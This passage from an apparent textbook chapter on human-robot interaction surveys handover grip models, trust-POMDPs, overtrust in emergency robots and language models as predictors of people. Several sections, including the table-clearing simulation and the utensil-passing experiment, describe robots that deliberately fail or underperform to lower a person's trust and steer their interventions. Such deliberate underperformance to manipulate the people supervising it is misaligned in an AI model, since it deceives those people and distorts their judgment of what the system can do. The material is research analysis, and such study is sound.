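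In simulated kitchens, the robot satisfied every constraint 92.0% of the time when it cooked near the person in its care, and 82.8% of the time with a caregiver present. Without the constraint system, the figures were 45.8% and 30.7%. These figures cover all the constraints together, so they don't show how often the blade pointed at someone. Five people took part in the real cooking scenario and rated the robot's safety highly. To protect the participants, the researchers didn't run the unconstrained version with a knife, so there is no comparison for those ratings.

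This robot detects where someone is within a few milliseconds and adjusts, but it doesn't predict where they will go next or how they will respond when the knife turns. That may be enough for chopping vegetables, where the person has no reason to touch the knife. In a handover, the person is supposed to reach for the knife, so a robot that backed away couldn't hand it over. To offer the handle, the robot would first have to put the knife down and pick it up by the blade.

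### Predicting the person's grip

A person who takes an object from a robot chooses among the grips the robot has left available. Bestick, Bajcsy and Dragan proposed in 2016 that people choose the grip that is most comfortable at that moment, even if it makes the object hard to put down later.

In the model, as Dragan describes it, the person and the robot share a reward, which is the negative of the person's physical discomfort. The person maximises it only for the current step t:

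u_Hᵗ*(u_Rᵗ) = argmax r_R(xᵗ, u_Rᵗ, u_Hᵗ), choosing u_Hᵗ

The robot takes this response into account and maximises the total over the whole task:

u_R* = argmax R_R(x⁰, u_R, u_H*(u_R)), choosing u_R

The second formula is the same as the one for the best-response car, except that the response comes from a myopic person who shares the robot's reward.

Suppose the robot can hold a mug in two ways, and each leaves the person two possible grips. The numbers are costs, so lower is better:

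| Robot's grasp | Person's grip | Discomfort now | Discomfort later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| A | Second | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | First | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | Second | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A robot that assumes the person plans ahead compares the best total under each grasp, 3 for A and 4 for B, and picks A. A myopic person then takes A's first grip, because 1 is less than 2, and ends up with a total of 9. A robot that assumes the person is myopic predicts totals of 9 for A and 4 for B, so it picks B and the person gets 4. Grasp B has no grip as good as A's second one, but the grip that feels easiest under B is also the better one overall.

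Dragan describes an experiment in which people took an object from a robot and placed it at a goal location. The robot used the myopic model to choose how to hold the object, so that the most comfortable grip at the handover would also be comfortable at the goal. This guided people towards grips that were better for the whole task. Dragan gives no figure for the size of the effect.

The experiment on drills and scissors shows that a robot's grasp can make the person's next task easier or harder. It does not show that people fail to look ahead, because when the gripper covers the handle, even someone who looks ahead has to change grip after taking the tool.

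There is also evidence that people do plan ahead when they pick things up. In one study that Ortenzi and colleagues' review cites, people moving an upright cylinder gripped it lower when they were going to place it higher. The myopic model is therefore too pessimistic as a general description of people, although it can still lead to good decisions. In the mug example, someone with foresight would also choose the first grip under B, so B costs 4 either way. If q is the chance that the person thinks ahead, A costs an average of

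3q + 9(1 − q) = 9 − 6q

which is below 4 only if q is greater than 5 in 6. The robot should choose B unless it is fairly sure that the person will plan ahead. It also needs to know what they are planning for. If they want to drink from the mug rather than put it on the shelf, the later costs in the table are the wrong ones.

### Learning what is comfortable

The robot also has to get the costs from somewhere. Designers have often written down what seemed like a reasonable measure of comfort, but people differ in strength, and some have injuries or stiff joints. Bestick, Pandya and colleagues, in *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, let the robot learn the costs by watching how someone takes objects. They use the noisy-rationality formula with a cost in place of a reward:

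P(q) ∝ exp(−C(q)), where C(q) = Σ wᵢ(qᵢ − qᵢ*)²

Here q is the set of joint angles in the person's arm, and q* is their most comfortable posture. The weight wᵢ measures how much they mind moving joint i away from that posture. The robot starts with a belief about q* and the weights and updates it by Bayes' rule after each handover.

Suppose a person can take a cup by bending either their elbow or their wrist 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) from its comfortable angle. If the weight is 2 for the elbow and 8 for the wrist, the costs are 0.5 and 2, and the formula gives an 82% chance that they bend the elbow. If they keep bending the wrist, the robot lowers its estimate of how much they mind doing so.

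Grasp B is still the better choice for the mug when people's choices are noisy. If people usually take the grip that is easier now but sometimes take the other, with probabilities given by the same formula, the average cost is 7.4 for grasp A and 4.5 for grasp B.

The way the robot offers an object affects what it learns about the person. A passive learner always offers the object in the way it currently estimates will be most comfortable. An active learner picks the offer that should reveal most about the person, much as the car in the previous section edged towards a driver to see how they would react. In simulations with a two-jointed arm, the active learner was faster, and the passive one still hadn't found the right joint weights after five handovers.

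The active learner's offers were less comfortable for the simulated person than the passive learner's, though, especially once the passive learner had a decent estimate. The discomfort may be worth it for a robot that will live with someone for years, but it is harder to justify for one that hands a stranger a single leaflet.

### Letting go

Finally, the robot predicts whether the person can hold the object if the gripper opens. The object falls if the gripper opens too early, and the person has to tug if it opens too late. Human givers loosen their grip as the receiver takes more of the weight, but keep gripping slightly harder than they need to. They also let go faster when the receiver's hand arrives faster. Ortenzi and colleagues' review describes the giver as responsible for the object's safety and the receiver for the timing.

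Many robots use a simpler rule, such as opening the gripper when they sense an upward pull. But a hand that brushes the object from below can produce the same force reading as a hand lifting it.

In *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (2026), Li, Shao and Hsu distinguish a firm grip from a resting hand by moving the object slightly. The robot considers target positions up to 2 centimetres above or below the gripper and measures how the person's hand resists the movement. A firm grip resists movement in both directions, while a hand resting against the underside resists only downward movement.

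The robot fits one straight line to the forces during upward movement and another to those during downward movement, and tracks the uncertainty in each slope. It lets go when it is 99% confident that the person can support half the object's weight and apply 0.5 newtons in either direction. Until then, it makes the small movement that it calculates would reduce its uncertainty most over the next quarter of a second.

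Twelve blindfolded people tested the method with 30 rigid objects. Each person took 10 of the objects with each of three release methods, for 120 handovers per method. The blindfolds kept people from compensating for the robot's mistakes. Three experts, who didn't know which method the robot was using, judged from video whether the person had a firm grip when the robot let go.

The probing method succeeded 97.5% of the time. A robot that let go as soon as it felt more than 1 newton of force succeeded 67.5% of the time, and often dropped the object almost as soon as a hand touched it. A third method waited until the participant had taken about 80% of the weight, with a minimum of 0.5 newtons for light objects. It succeeded 65.0% of the time, releasing light objects too early and sometimes holding on to heavy ones until the participant gave up.

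Probing was the most reliable method, but participants gave the probing robot 63.5 on a 100-point usability scale, compared with 67.9 for the robot that let go at the first touch. Some complained that the probing took too long. People might be more patient if the robot were passing them a glass or a surgical instrument, since dropping one could do more harm than dropping a toothbrush in a laboratory.

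The probing robot mostly reacts to the person. It predicts how much force their hand will return in the next fraction of a second, but not which grip they will choose, so the probing can work even if the robot has misjudged how the person would take the object. It tests only vertical movement, and a strong sideways push can look like a firm grip. It also cannot tell a good grip from a merely firm one. A hand clenched around a knife's blade could pass the test, so the robot still has to offer the handle.

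## Planning around a person's trust in the robot

People sometimes stop a robot from doing something it can do well. Chen and colleagues saw this when people cleared a table with a robot arm. The arm could handle every object, but newcomers were afraid it would break the wine glass, so they moved the glass themselves. The robot might have avoided this by showing them what it could do before it reached for the glass. To plan that, it needs a human model that predicts how a person's trust will change and what they will do at each level of trust.

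Chen and colleagues built such a model as a POMDP whose hidden state is the person's trust, and called it a *trust-POMDP*. Zhang and Soh later used a language model for the same kind of prediction in their utensil experiment.

### Trust as a number from 1 to 7

The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. At each step, the robot reaches for one object, and the person either stays put or intervenes and moves it themselves. The team's reward depends on the object and the outcome:

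| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

Dropping a bottle carries no penalty because the person can just pick it up. An intervention scores lower than a success because it takes the person some effort.

The model represents trust as a whole number θ from 1 to 7. To measure it, the researchers averaged people's answers to four questions, such as how far they could count on the robot to do its job. After each object, the model draws a new level of trust θ′ from a bell curve:

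θ′ ~ Normal(aθ + c, σ²)

The numbers a, c and σ depend on the object and on whether the robot succeeded, the robot failed, or the person intervened. The model converts the result back into probabilities for the seven levels.

*Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) based its model on data from 76 people who never saw the robot fail. The extended version added people who saw the robot fail often, for a total of 222. All of them watched videos online and reported their trust after every object.

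Trust rose after successes, most of all for people with low trust, and fell after failures, most of all for people with high trust. The formula can produce this pattern. For example, with made-up values of 0.8 for a and 1.4 for c after a success, trust of 3 rises to 3.8 on average, while trust of 6 rises only to 6.2. If a is 0.7 and c is 0.5 after a failure, trust of 3 falls to 2.6 and trust of 6 falls to 4.7.

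After people intervened, their trust in the robot stayed about the same or fell slightly. This is a problem for a robot that starts with the glass, because a person who takes over never sees that the robot could have carried it.

### From trust to a choice

The next part of the model links trust to what the person does. It first converts trust into p, the chance of success that the person expects:

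p = S(kθ + m), where S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

S turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and k and m are fitted separately for each object. The person then stays put with probability

P(stay put) = S(p × reward for success + (1 − p) × reward for failure)

This is noisy rationality with β = 1, applied to a choice between letting the robot continue and intervening, which is worth 0.

If a person gives the robot a 0.6 chance with the glass, letting it continue is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 9 = −1.8 points to them, and they do so with probability 0.14. The same calculation for the other objects gives:

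| Expected chance of success | Lets it take the bottle | Lets it take the can | Lets it take the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Using the same chance for all three objects is a simplification, since a person may well expect the robot to handle bottles better than glasses.

Extra confidence in the robot hardly affects what happens with the bottles, but it makes the person about six times as likely to let the robot take the glass. For a robot that never fails, the average reward from the glass rises from 0.43 points to 2.57. It therefore makes sense for the robot to move the bottles first if that raises the person's confidence.

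The robot keeps a belief about the seven levels and updates it after each response. Bottles are a poor way to measure trust. Suppose the robot thinks a person is equally likely to expect a 0.6 or a 0.9 chance of success with every object. If the person lets it take a bottle, its belief in the higher value rises only to 52%. The same response raises the belief to 67% for the can and 86% for the glass.

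Chen and colleagues used an approximate POMDP solver to compute the best next object for every belief in advance. The number of states quadruples with each object added to the table, so they estimate that this solver could handle about nine objects. A planner that searches only from the current belief could handle more.

### Clearing the table with people

The researchers compared this lookahead plan with a myopic plan, which assumed that p never changes. Under that assumption, the order of the objects has no effect on what people do, and the robot's only reason to collect the larger rewards sooner is the discount factor of 0.99. The myopic robot took the glass first, then the can and then the bottles, while the lookahead robot took the three bottles first, then the can and then the glass.

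In the online experiment, people again watched videos and chose whether to intervene, 101 with the lookahead robot and 100 with the myopic one. In the laboratory, 20 people worked with a real arm, 10 for each plan, and could press a button to stop it. The robot never failed in either experiment.

| | Online | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions on the can, compared with the myopic robot | 54% lower | 100% lower (none) |
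| Interventions on the glass, compared with the myopic robot | 31% lower | 71% lower |
| Test of the difference in total reward | F(1,199) = 7.81, p = 0.006 | F(1,18) = 11.22, p = 0.004 |
| Size of the difference, in standard deviations | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The lookahead robot earned significantly more in both experiments. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller online difference partly to inattentive participants and partly to the videos. But each laboratory group had only 10 people, so the true effect in the laboratory could be much smaller or larger than 1.5.

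Average trust hardly differed between the two robots, even though people intervened less with the lookahead one. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because early successes raise trust more than later ones. Some people let the myopic robot take the glass at the start, and their trust rose sharply, which offset the effect of other people's interventions on the average. The lookahead robot did better because it attempted the glass when trust was already high.

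The evidence for the trust model is weaker than the evidence for the plan. The model with trust fitted people's choices only slightly better than the one without it, with a log-likelihood of −153.37 against −156.40 (closer to zero is better). It also has two parameters for each object instead of one, and extra parameters usually improve the fit. The Akaike criterion, a common way to correct for this, subtracts one point of log-likelihood per parameter, which would cancel almost all of the advantage. People also varied a lot, and the model did not account for those differences.

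The experiments also did not include a robot that simply moved the safest objects first. Such a robot would have followed the same order as the lookahead plan without estimating anyone's trust. A trust model should be more useful when the best order depends on the person, for example if some people would let the robot take the glass straight away.

Chen and colleagues later refitted the model to the laboratory data so that early successes counted for more. In the new plan, the robot moves the can second, because succeeding with it then raises trust more than succeeding later. They did not test this plan with people.

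### When the best plan lowers trust

The best plan changes completely if the robot is bad at carrying glasses. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues assumed that it would drop the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try is then worth an average of

0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8

so the robot does better if the person intervenes. The planner moved the glass to the start, when trust was lowest and the person was most likely to take over.

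The researchers then allowed the robot to fail on purpose and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. Under the new plan, the robot starts with the can to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person lets it take the can, it deliberately fails with the bottles before reaching for the glass, so that the person is more likely to stop it from taking the glass. If the person stops it from taking the can, their trust is already low enough, and the robot goes for the glass without failing on purpose.

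Cutting the bottle reward makes failing with the bottles easier to justify. If the robot fails with all three, it gives up at most 0.9 points. That is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points less likely to let the robot take the glass, since 0.9/7.8 is about 0.12. At the original reward of 1 point per bottle, the robot could give up 3 points, and the person would have to become 38 percentage points less likely to let it take the glass.

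Chen and colleagues compared this plan with one that maximised trust. The trust-maximising plan starts with the glass, because a person who intervenes early never sees the robot drop it. In 10,000 simulated runs of each, the plan with deliberate failures averaged −1.33 and the trust-maximising plan −1.67. The difference is only 0.1 standard deviations and is statistically significant mainly because there were so many runs.

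The simulated people also followed the model that the robot used to plan, which is the most favourable test possible. Failing on purpose helps the robot score points only if people who have seen it fail become more likely to step in. A later section discusses whether a robot should fail on purpose.

### People who follow a robot that has failed

*Overtrust* is trust that exceeds what the robot can do. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* that designers should aim for "justified trust", which matches the robot's real abilities. Experience with a robot can help correct people's expectations, but one well-known experiment suggests that seeing it make a few mistakes may not be enough.

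Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire with artificial smoke and a real alarm. Before the alarm, a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher led each volunteer to a conference room (Georgia Tech, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, 2016). For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and drove in circles on the way. When the alarm sounded, the volunteers opened the door and saw smoke and the robot, which pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked exit they had come in through.

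All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it guide them badly. In smaller follow-up tests, which brought the total to 42 volunteers, the researchers tried other kinds of failure. For several people, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. Volunteers questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. Some still followed it when it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

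The volunteers may have followed the robot for reasons other than trust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several that the researchers considered: people may have known they weren't in real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Most of the volunteers were college students, who may be unusually trusting of technology. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that made mistakes.

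The choice rule from the table-clearing model shows how someone could distrust a robot and still follow it. In that model, overruling the robot is always worth 0. In a corridor full of smoke, ignoring the robot might be worth about −5. Someone who values following it at −1.8, like the doubtful person with the glass, would then follow it with probability S(5 − 1.8), or 96%. A planner that kept the value of ignoring the robot at 0 would expect them to ignore it most of the time.

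This is a problem for a robot that fails on purpose. A person who is rushed or sees no good alternative may watch it fail with three bottles and still let it take the glass. The table-clearing model was fitted to people who weren't under that kind of pressure. Researchers have found it difficult to stage realistic emergencies with people in a building, and *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes a virtual version meant to make such experiments easier.

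How much trust a person loses also depends on the kind of failure. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed people online videos of a robot moving objects. After each video, participants bet money either on the robot's success or on a coin toss. They lost more confidence when the robot fumbled an object or froze than when it picked the wrong object or put one in the wrong place. Some participants mistook these wrong choices for successes. Two later successes restored their confidence, so a robot that had lowered someone's trust on purpose would need to reach for the glass before succeeding at anything else.

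### Trust in one task and trust in another

Using a single number for trust also means assuming that people trust the robot equally at every task. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption with 32 people in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*. In one part of the experiment, a real household robot picked up objects or drove around a room. In the other, a simulated car parked or drove through junctions in virtual reality. Participants rated their trust in the robot's ability to do three tasks before and after watching it succeed at two other tasks or fail at two.

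People trusted the household robot about as much with a task of the same type as with the task they had just watched, with a difference of only 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. For a task of the other type, the difference was 1.78 points. What people saw also changed how much they trusted the robot with the other type of task, but by less. After seeing the household robot succeed, they extended their trust more readily to tasks they considered easier.

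These results give some support to moving bottles before a glass to build trust, because both are picking tasks. They give less support to building trust in the robot's handling of glasses by having it drive neatly around the kitchen. Moving a glass is also harder than moving a bottle, and trust transfers less readily from an easier task to a harder one than the reverse.

Soh and colleagues replaced the single number with a function that gives a level of trust for each task. It uses short descriptions of the tasks, such as "Pick and place a glass cup", to estimate how similar they are. If the robot fails with a plastic cup, the function therefore predicts a larger drop in trust for handling a glass cup than for navigation. Their models predicted trust in the robot on new tasks, and among new people, better than earlier single-number models.

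### Asking for help when trust is low

A later experiment found that success at easy tasks may do nothing to rebuild trust. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), people supervised a simulated robot as it collected objects from grocery shelves. For each object, the robot could ask the person to steer the arm with a joystick or try alone, in which case the person could interrupt. The robot succeeded at 97% of easy tasks and 75% of hard ones, where obstacles stood in the way.

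Mangalindan and colleagues fitted a model with two levels of trust, high and low, to data from 33 people:

| What happened | Estimated effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Success at an easy task | Low trust stayed low |
| Success at a hard task | Low trust became high 64% of the time |
| Failure at an easy task | High trust became low 71% of the time |
| Failure at a hard task | High trust became low 33% of the time |
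| Asking for help with a hard task | Low trust became high 13% of the time |

Failing at an easy task lowered people's trust more than failing at a hard one, and succeeding at an easy task gave them little new information. If the same were true at the table, a robot could move all three bottles without making someone who already distrusted it any more likely to let it move the glass. The two findings may still be compatible, because most of Mangalindan and colleagues' participants began with high trust and had already seen the robot at work.

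Some of the estimates are very uncertain. The 64% estimate has a standard error of 27 percentage points. The 13% estimate has a standard error of 17 points, so asking for help may have no effect on trust.

The robot scored 3 points for succeeding alone, 1 for asking for help and 0 if the person interrupted, and lost 4 for failing. Under the resulting plan, the robot tried every easy task alone. It tried a hard task alone only if its estimated probability that the person's trust was high exceeded about 73%, and otherwise asked for help.

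Most of this rule follows from the immediate rewards. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard task is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. People with high trust allowed 94% of these attempts and people with low trust allowed 43%, so trying is worth 1.18 points with high trust and 0.54 with low trust. Asking is always worth 1. If b is the belief that trust is high, trying alone is better when

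0.54 + 0.64b > 1

which again gives a threshold of about 73%. In this task, the robot apparently gained a lot from knowing the person's current level of trust and very little from planning how to change it.

Mangalindan and colleagues then compared this robot with one that ignored trust, using data from 18 new participants. The comparison robot never asked for help, because trying a hard task was worth 1.02 points on average across all levels of trust and asking was worth 1. The trust-aware robot had a median score of 84, compared with 69 for the other (p = 0.0007). Participants also reported more trust in the trust-aware robot afterwards.

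A robot may also need to know whether the person is paying attention. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) describes a similar collecting task in which people also had to track a moving target. The robot estimated their trust and their attention to the tracking task from their behavior. Participants interrupted it 16 times in total, compared with 23 times for a robot that always tried alone.

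These models have to be fitted again for each new setting. Mangalindan and colleagues estimated an 82% chance that a person started with high trust. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimated a 94% chance that a person started with low trust, using data from 16 online participants. The paper suggests this may be because the participants were older and had seen the robot fail during practice. "High" and "low" don't necessarily mean the same thing in the two models, but a planner that used the wrong starting value would misjudge many people's first decisions.

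### Trust in a car that has to merge

At the table, the person and the robot want the same thing, so trust in a capable robot helps both. On the road, their goals can conflict, and a driver who trusts a self-driving car because it always gives way may stop making room for it. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner for this conflict, building on Sagheb and colleagues' work on drivers who adapt to a self-driving car over repeated encounters.

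The planner estimates φ, a number from 0 to 1 that represents how strongly the driver expects the car to yield. It also estimates how much the driver currently cares about making progress compared with avoiding a collision. This priority can change within seconds, while φ changes gradually over many encounters.

The planner then scores the car's possible movements with two costs:

influence cost = 0.8(1 − H)² + 0.2φ²

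trust cost = 0.9H² + 0.1(1 − φ)²

H, the entropy of the driver's expectation, is 1 when φ is 0.5 and falls towards 0 as φ approaches 0 or 1. For a driver who is 90% sure the car will yield, the influence cost is 0.39 and the trust cost is 0.20. For a driver who is 50% sure, the influence cost falls to 0.05 and the trust cost rises to 0.93. The planner therefore uses predictability as a stand-in for trust and never estimates how much the driver trusts the car.

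One version of the car used only the trust cost, and another used only the influence cost. A third, adaptive version switched from the trust cost to the influence cost if fewer than 60% of its last five merges had succeeded or if φ rose above 0.7, and switched back once neither was true. All three versions rejected movements whose predicted cost for the merge itself, including collision risk, was too high.

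Thirty people drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, and met each version 20 times in a row. They then rated it on seven-point scales:

| Version of the car | Median trust that it would behave safely | Median comfort | How far drivers got in their lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust only | 5 | 5 | Furthest, and further over time |
| Adaptive | 3 | 4 | Significantly less than with trust only |
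| Influence only | 2 | 2 | About the same as with the adaptive car |

Drivers gave the highest trust rating to the car they learned to take advantage of. The adaptive car was about as good as the influence-only car at getting drivers to yield, and drivers trusted it significantly more. But its median trust rating was below the scale's midpoint, and drivers found it harder to anticipate than the car that used only the trust cost.

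## Language models as predictors of people, and the utensil-passing experiment

Chen and colleagues needed data from 222 people to fit a trust model for one table with three kinds of object on it. A household robot would have to handle hundreds of kinds, and nobody is likely to collect trust ratings for all of them. Large language models have learned from a huge amount of writing by and about people, so a designer could use one to predict what a person would do. Zhang and Soh tested this idea *zero-shot*, meaning without first training the models on examples of the task.

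### From a description to a probability

A language model takes a text, called a prompt, and assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that could come next. In Zhang and Soh's method, the prompt describes the rules of the task, what the robot and the person have done so far, and what the robot is about to do. It ends with a multiple-choice question, such as whether the person will (A) intervene or (B) stay put. The planner uses the probabilities of "A" and "B" as its prediction. The answers are single letters because a language model tends to assign lower probabilities to longer answers simply because they are longer.

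The history goes into the prompt as plain text, so the designer doesn't have to decide in advance how to compress it into a level of trust. But the planner needs a separate prediction for every history it considers. This is manageable with four or five objects but would take a lot of computation with twenty.

Zhang and Soh used two models: text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the much smaller FLAN-T5-XXL, which anyone can download. They first checked the predictions on three existing datasets:

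- MANNERS-DB contains simulated household scenes in which a robot does something such as vacuuming. Fifteen people rated how appropriate each action was, and the models had to predict the ratings in 800 scenes.
- Trust-Transfer comes from Soh and colleagues' experiment with a household robot and a simulated car. The models had to predict 189 sets of trust ratings that people gave after watching the robot succeed or fail.
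- SocialIQA has 1,954 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations between people, with no robots involved.

The table shows the errors, along with those of a model trained specifically for each dataset. Each row has its own scale.

| Dataset | text-davinci-003 | FLAN-T5-XXL | Purpose-built model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANNERS-DB | 0.737 | 0.739 | 0.764 |
| Trust-Transfer | 0.158 | 0.211 | 0.159 |
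| SocialIQA | 0.278 | 0.181 | 0.340 |

The language models mostly matched or beat models trained on data for the task. However, the raw datasets behind the two robot tests were public, so the language models may have been trained on them.

FLAN-T5 did poorly on trust because the prompt listed each person's earlier ratings in the same format as the question, and the model tended to copy them. When Zhang and Soh changed the wording, its error fell from 0.211 to 0.165. A designer who had tried only the first prompt would have underestimated the model, and a robot using that prompt would have predicted that people's trust would barely change.

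A planner also needs to know how much people vary. On MANNERS-DB, text-davinci-003 underestimated this variation (its predictions had less than two-thirds the entropy of the human ratings), while FLAN-T5 overestimated it.

### Fifty-six questions about personal space

text-davinci-003 did worst on the most intrusive actions. It agreed with most raters about carrying small objects in 96% of scenes, but about vacuuming in only 56% and mopping in 52%. Whether vacuuming bothers someone depends largely on where they are standing.

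Zhang and Soh found that the robot's working area clearly invaded someone's personal space in 56 of the 89 mistakes on vacuuming and mopping. They asked both models directly whether the robot would intrude in these cases, and both got all 56 wrong. Prompting text-davinci-003 to reason step by step raised its score to 15 of 56. One of its wrong answers gave the nearest person's distance from the robot as 0.53 metres and the robot's working area as 2 metres, followed by the conclusion that the robot would not intrude.

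A model had already misjudged these scenes, so the score exaggerates how often it would fail on a typical one. Still, comparing 0.53 with 2 takes only a line of ordinary code. Zhang and Soh concluded that language models are better suited to predicting task-level choices, such as whether someone will intervene, and that a robot may need other models for geometry and movement.

### Clearing the table again

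They then used the language models for planning, starting with the table of bottles, a can and a wine glass. The best version of text-davinci-003 first predicted how each event would change the person's trust, then predicted whether the person would trust the robot with the next object. Over 10,000 simulated runs, it earned an average of 6.17 points out of 8, the same as the trust-POMDP. People intervened on the glass 35.2% of the time with both planners.

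This is impressive for a model with no data from the task. However, it shows that the language model led to an equally good plan for people simulated by Chen and colleagues' own code, which is weaker evidence about real people. The plan is also fairly easy to get right because, with three identical bottles, there are only 20 possible orders, and rather different predictions can produce the same one.

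### The knife at the sink

The utensil-passing experiment tested a new plan on real people. The robot arm at the sink had to pass four dirty utensils: a spatula, an egg whisk, a pair of scissors and a knife. A handover succeeded only if the person could easily take the clean handle.

The score rose by 1 point for a success, fell by 1 for a failure, and stayed the same if the person fetched the utensil themselves. The participants knew these rules but didn't know that the robot would always drop the knife, which took 10 points off the score and ended the task. The robot could also fail on purpose with any of the other utensils by holding out the dirty end.

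Zhang and Soh recruited 65 people aged 22 to 54 on their university campus and randomly assigned each to one of two robots. For safety, participants watched a recorded video of the robot at each turn and chose what to do, instead of handling real utensils.

The robot with the myopic plan passed the spatula, whisk, scissors and knife in that order and never failed on purpose. The robot with the lookahead plan used text-davinci-003 as its human model. It also started with the spatula and the whisk, but if the person let it pass both, it fumbled the scissors on purpose before offering the knife.

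| | Myopic plan | Lookahead plan |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 32 |
| Let the robot pass the knife | 21 (64%) | 9 (28%) |
| Average score | −4.24 | −1.88 |

The difference in score was statistically significant, though not by much (p = 0.042).

Fumbling the scissors turns a gain of 1 point into a loss of 1, so it costs 2 points. If it lowers the chance that the person accepts the knife by d, it saves an average of 10d points. It therefore pays when

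10d > 2

or when acceptance falls by more than 20 percentage points. If dropping the knife cost only 2 points, no fumble could pay for itself.

Fourteen of the 15 people (93%) who saw the myopic robot pass the scissors properly let it pass the knife, compared with 2 of the 20 (10%) who saw the lookahead robot fumble them. That drop avoids a loss of about 8.3 points in exchange for giving up 2.

People ended up in these two subgroups partly through their own earlier choices, so the full groups give a fairer comparison. Acceptance of the knife was 36 percentage points lower in the lookahead group, which avoided a loss of about 3.6 points per person. Twenty of the group's 32 members saw the fumble, which reduced the group's average by 1.25 points. The net gain of about 2.3 points is close to the measured difference of 2.36.

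The experiment supports looking ahead, but it doesn't show that the robot needed a language model to do so. A trust model fitted to data, or a designer who told the robot to fumble the scissors, might have produced the same plan. The experiment also didn't include a robot that told people it couldn't handle knives, though Zhang and Soh suggest verbal communication as an alternative for future work.

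### The people who took the whisk

Five people in the lookahead group let the robot pass the spatula but fetched the whisk themselves. The language model predicted that they wouldn't trust the robot with the knife either, so the robot offered to pass the knife next, without fumbling anything. All five people let the robot pass it.

They explained that the knife's handle was more like the spatula's, while the whisk's was shorter and looked harder for the robot to grip. Two people who accepted the knife after seeing the fumble similarly said that the scissors were a different shape from the other utensils. The robot had treated one refusal as a sign of general distrust, but these people were judging each utensil by its shape.

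This mistake accounts for five of the lookahead robot's nine dropped knives. If those five people had fetched the knife themselves, the group's average score would have been at least 1.6 points higher.

A more cautious plan could have allowed for the possibility that the prediction was wrong. Let q be the chance that someone who has just fetched the whisk will accept the knife. Suppose they would also let the robot pass the scissors, and that a fumble would reduce their acceptance of the knife to 10%, as it did for the others. Offering the knife straight away is worth

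−10q + (1 − q) = 1 − 11q

because the robot can still earn a point for the scissors if the person takes the knife. Fumbling first is worth −1 − 0.1 × 10 = −2. The robot should therefore offer the knife immediately only if q is below about 27%. One refusal of a whisk seems like thin evidence for that.

The words "egg whisk" don't specify the handle's length, so better reasoning about people wouldn't have been enough to fix the prediction. Soh and colleagues' trust model also estimated the similarity of two tasks from short descriptions, so it could have made the same mistake. A model that takes images of the utensils as input has a better chance of predicting correctly.

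### Newer models as stand-ins for people

OpenAI has since retired text-davinci-003, and current models are far more capable than the two used in the experiment. Testing has been uneven, however. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 studies that combined language models with robots and found that the research was largely exploratory and used a wide range of set-ups and measures.

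An early test of GPT-4 gave a reason to be careful about good scores. *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could predict how a person watching a robot would see its behaviour, for example whether they could tell where the robot was heading. GPT-4 did very well on the original questions, but its performance broke down when trivial or irrelevant details were added to the descriptions.

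More recent models still have trouble capturing how much people differ. *InterSocialBench* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) described 210 situations in the home to 100 people and asked what a companion robot should do. In one, the robot's battery was low and it had to move somewhere in 25 minutes. Each person marked which actions were appropriate or inappropriate and picked a favourite. Seven language models answered the same questions while playing 16 different personalities.

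The most common answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol matched a person's favourite 41.0% of the time, compared with 10.3% for a random choice. Even a robot that always gave the most popular human choice for each situation would have matched only 49.1%. When the researchers repeated one question, 43 people picked the same favourite as before and 56 picked a different one, although some of them may not have been paying attention.

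GPT-5.6-sol was also fairly good at avoiding unwelcome behaviour, choosing something the person had marked as inappropriate 11.7% of the time, compared with 37.3% for a random choice. For many decisions in a home, avoiding inappropriate choices may matter more than finding the person's favourite.

The models' answers varied much less than people's. With equal numbers of responses, people picked an average of 4.68 different favourites per situation, while the models picked between 2.06 and 3.46. Asking a model to play 16 personalities didn't produce the variety of a real group. On MANNERS-DB, text-davinci-003's answers also varied less than people's.

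Predictions that are too narrow can make a robot overconfident. In the earlier doorway example, if the robot's human model puts the chance that a person keeps walking at 5%, the robot expects to gain 1.4 points by going. If 25% of people actually keep walking, it loses 1 point on average.

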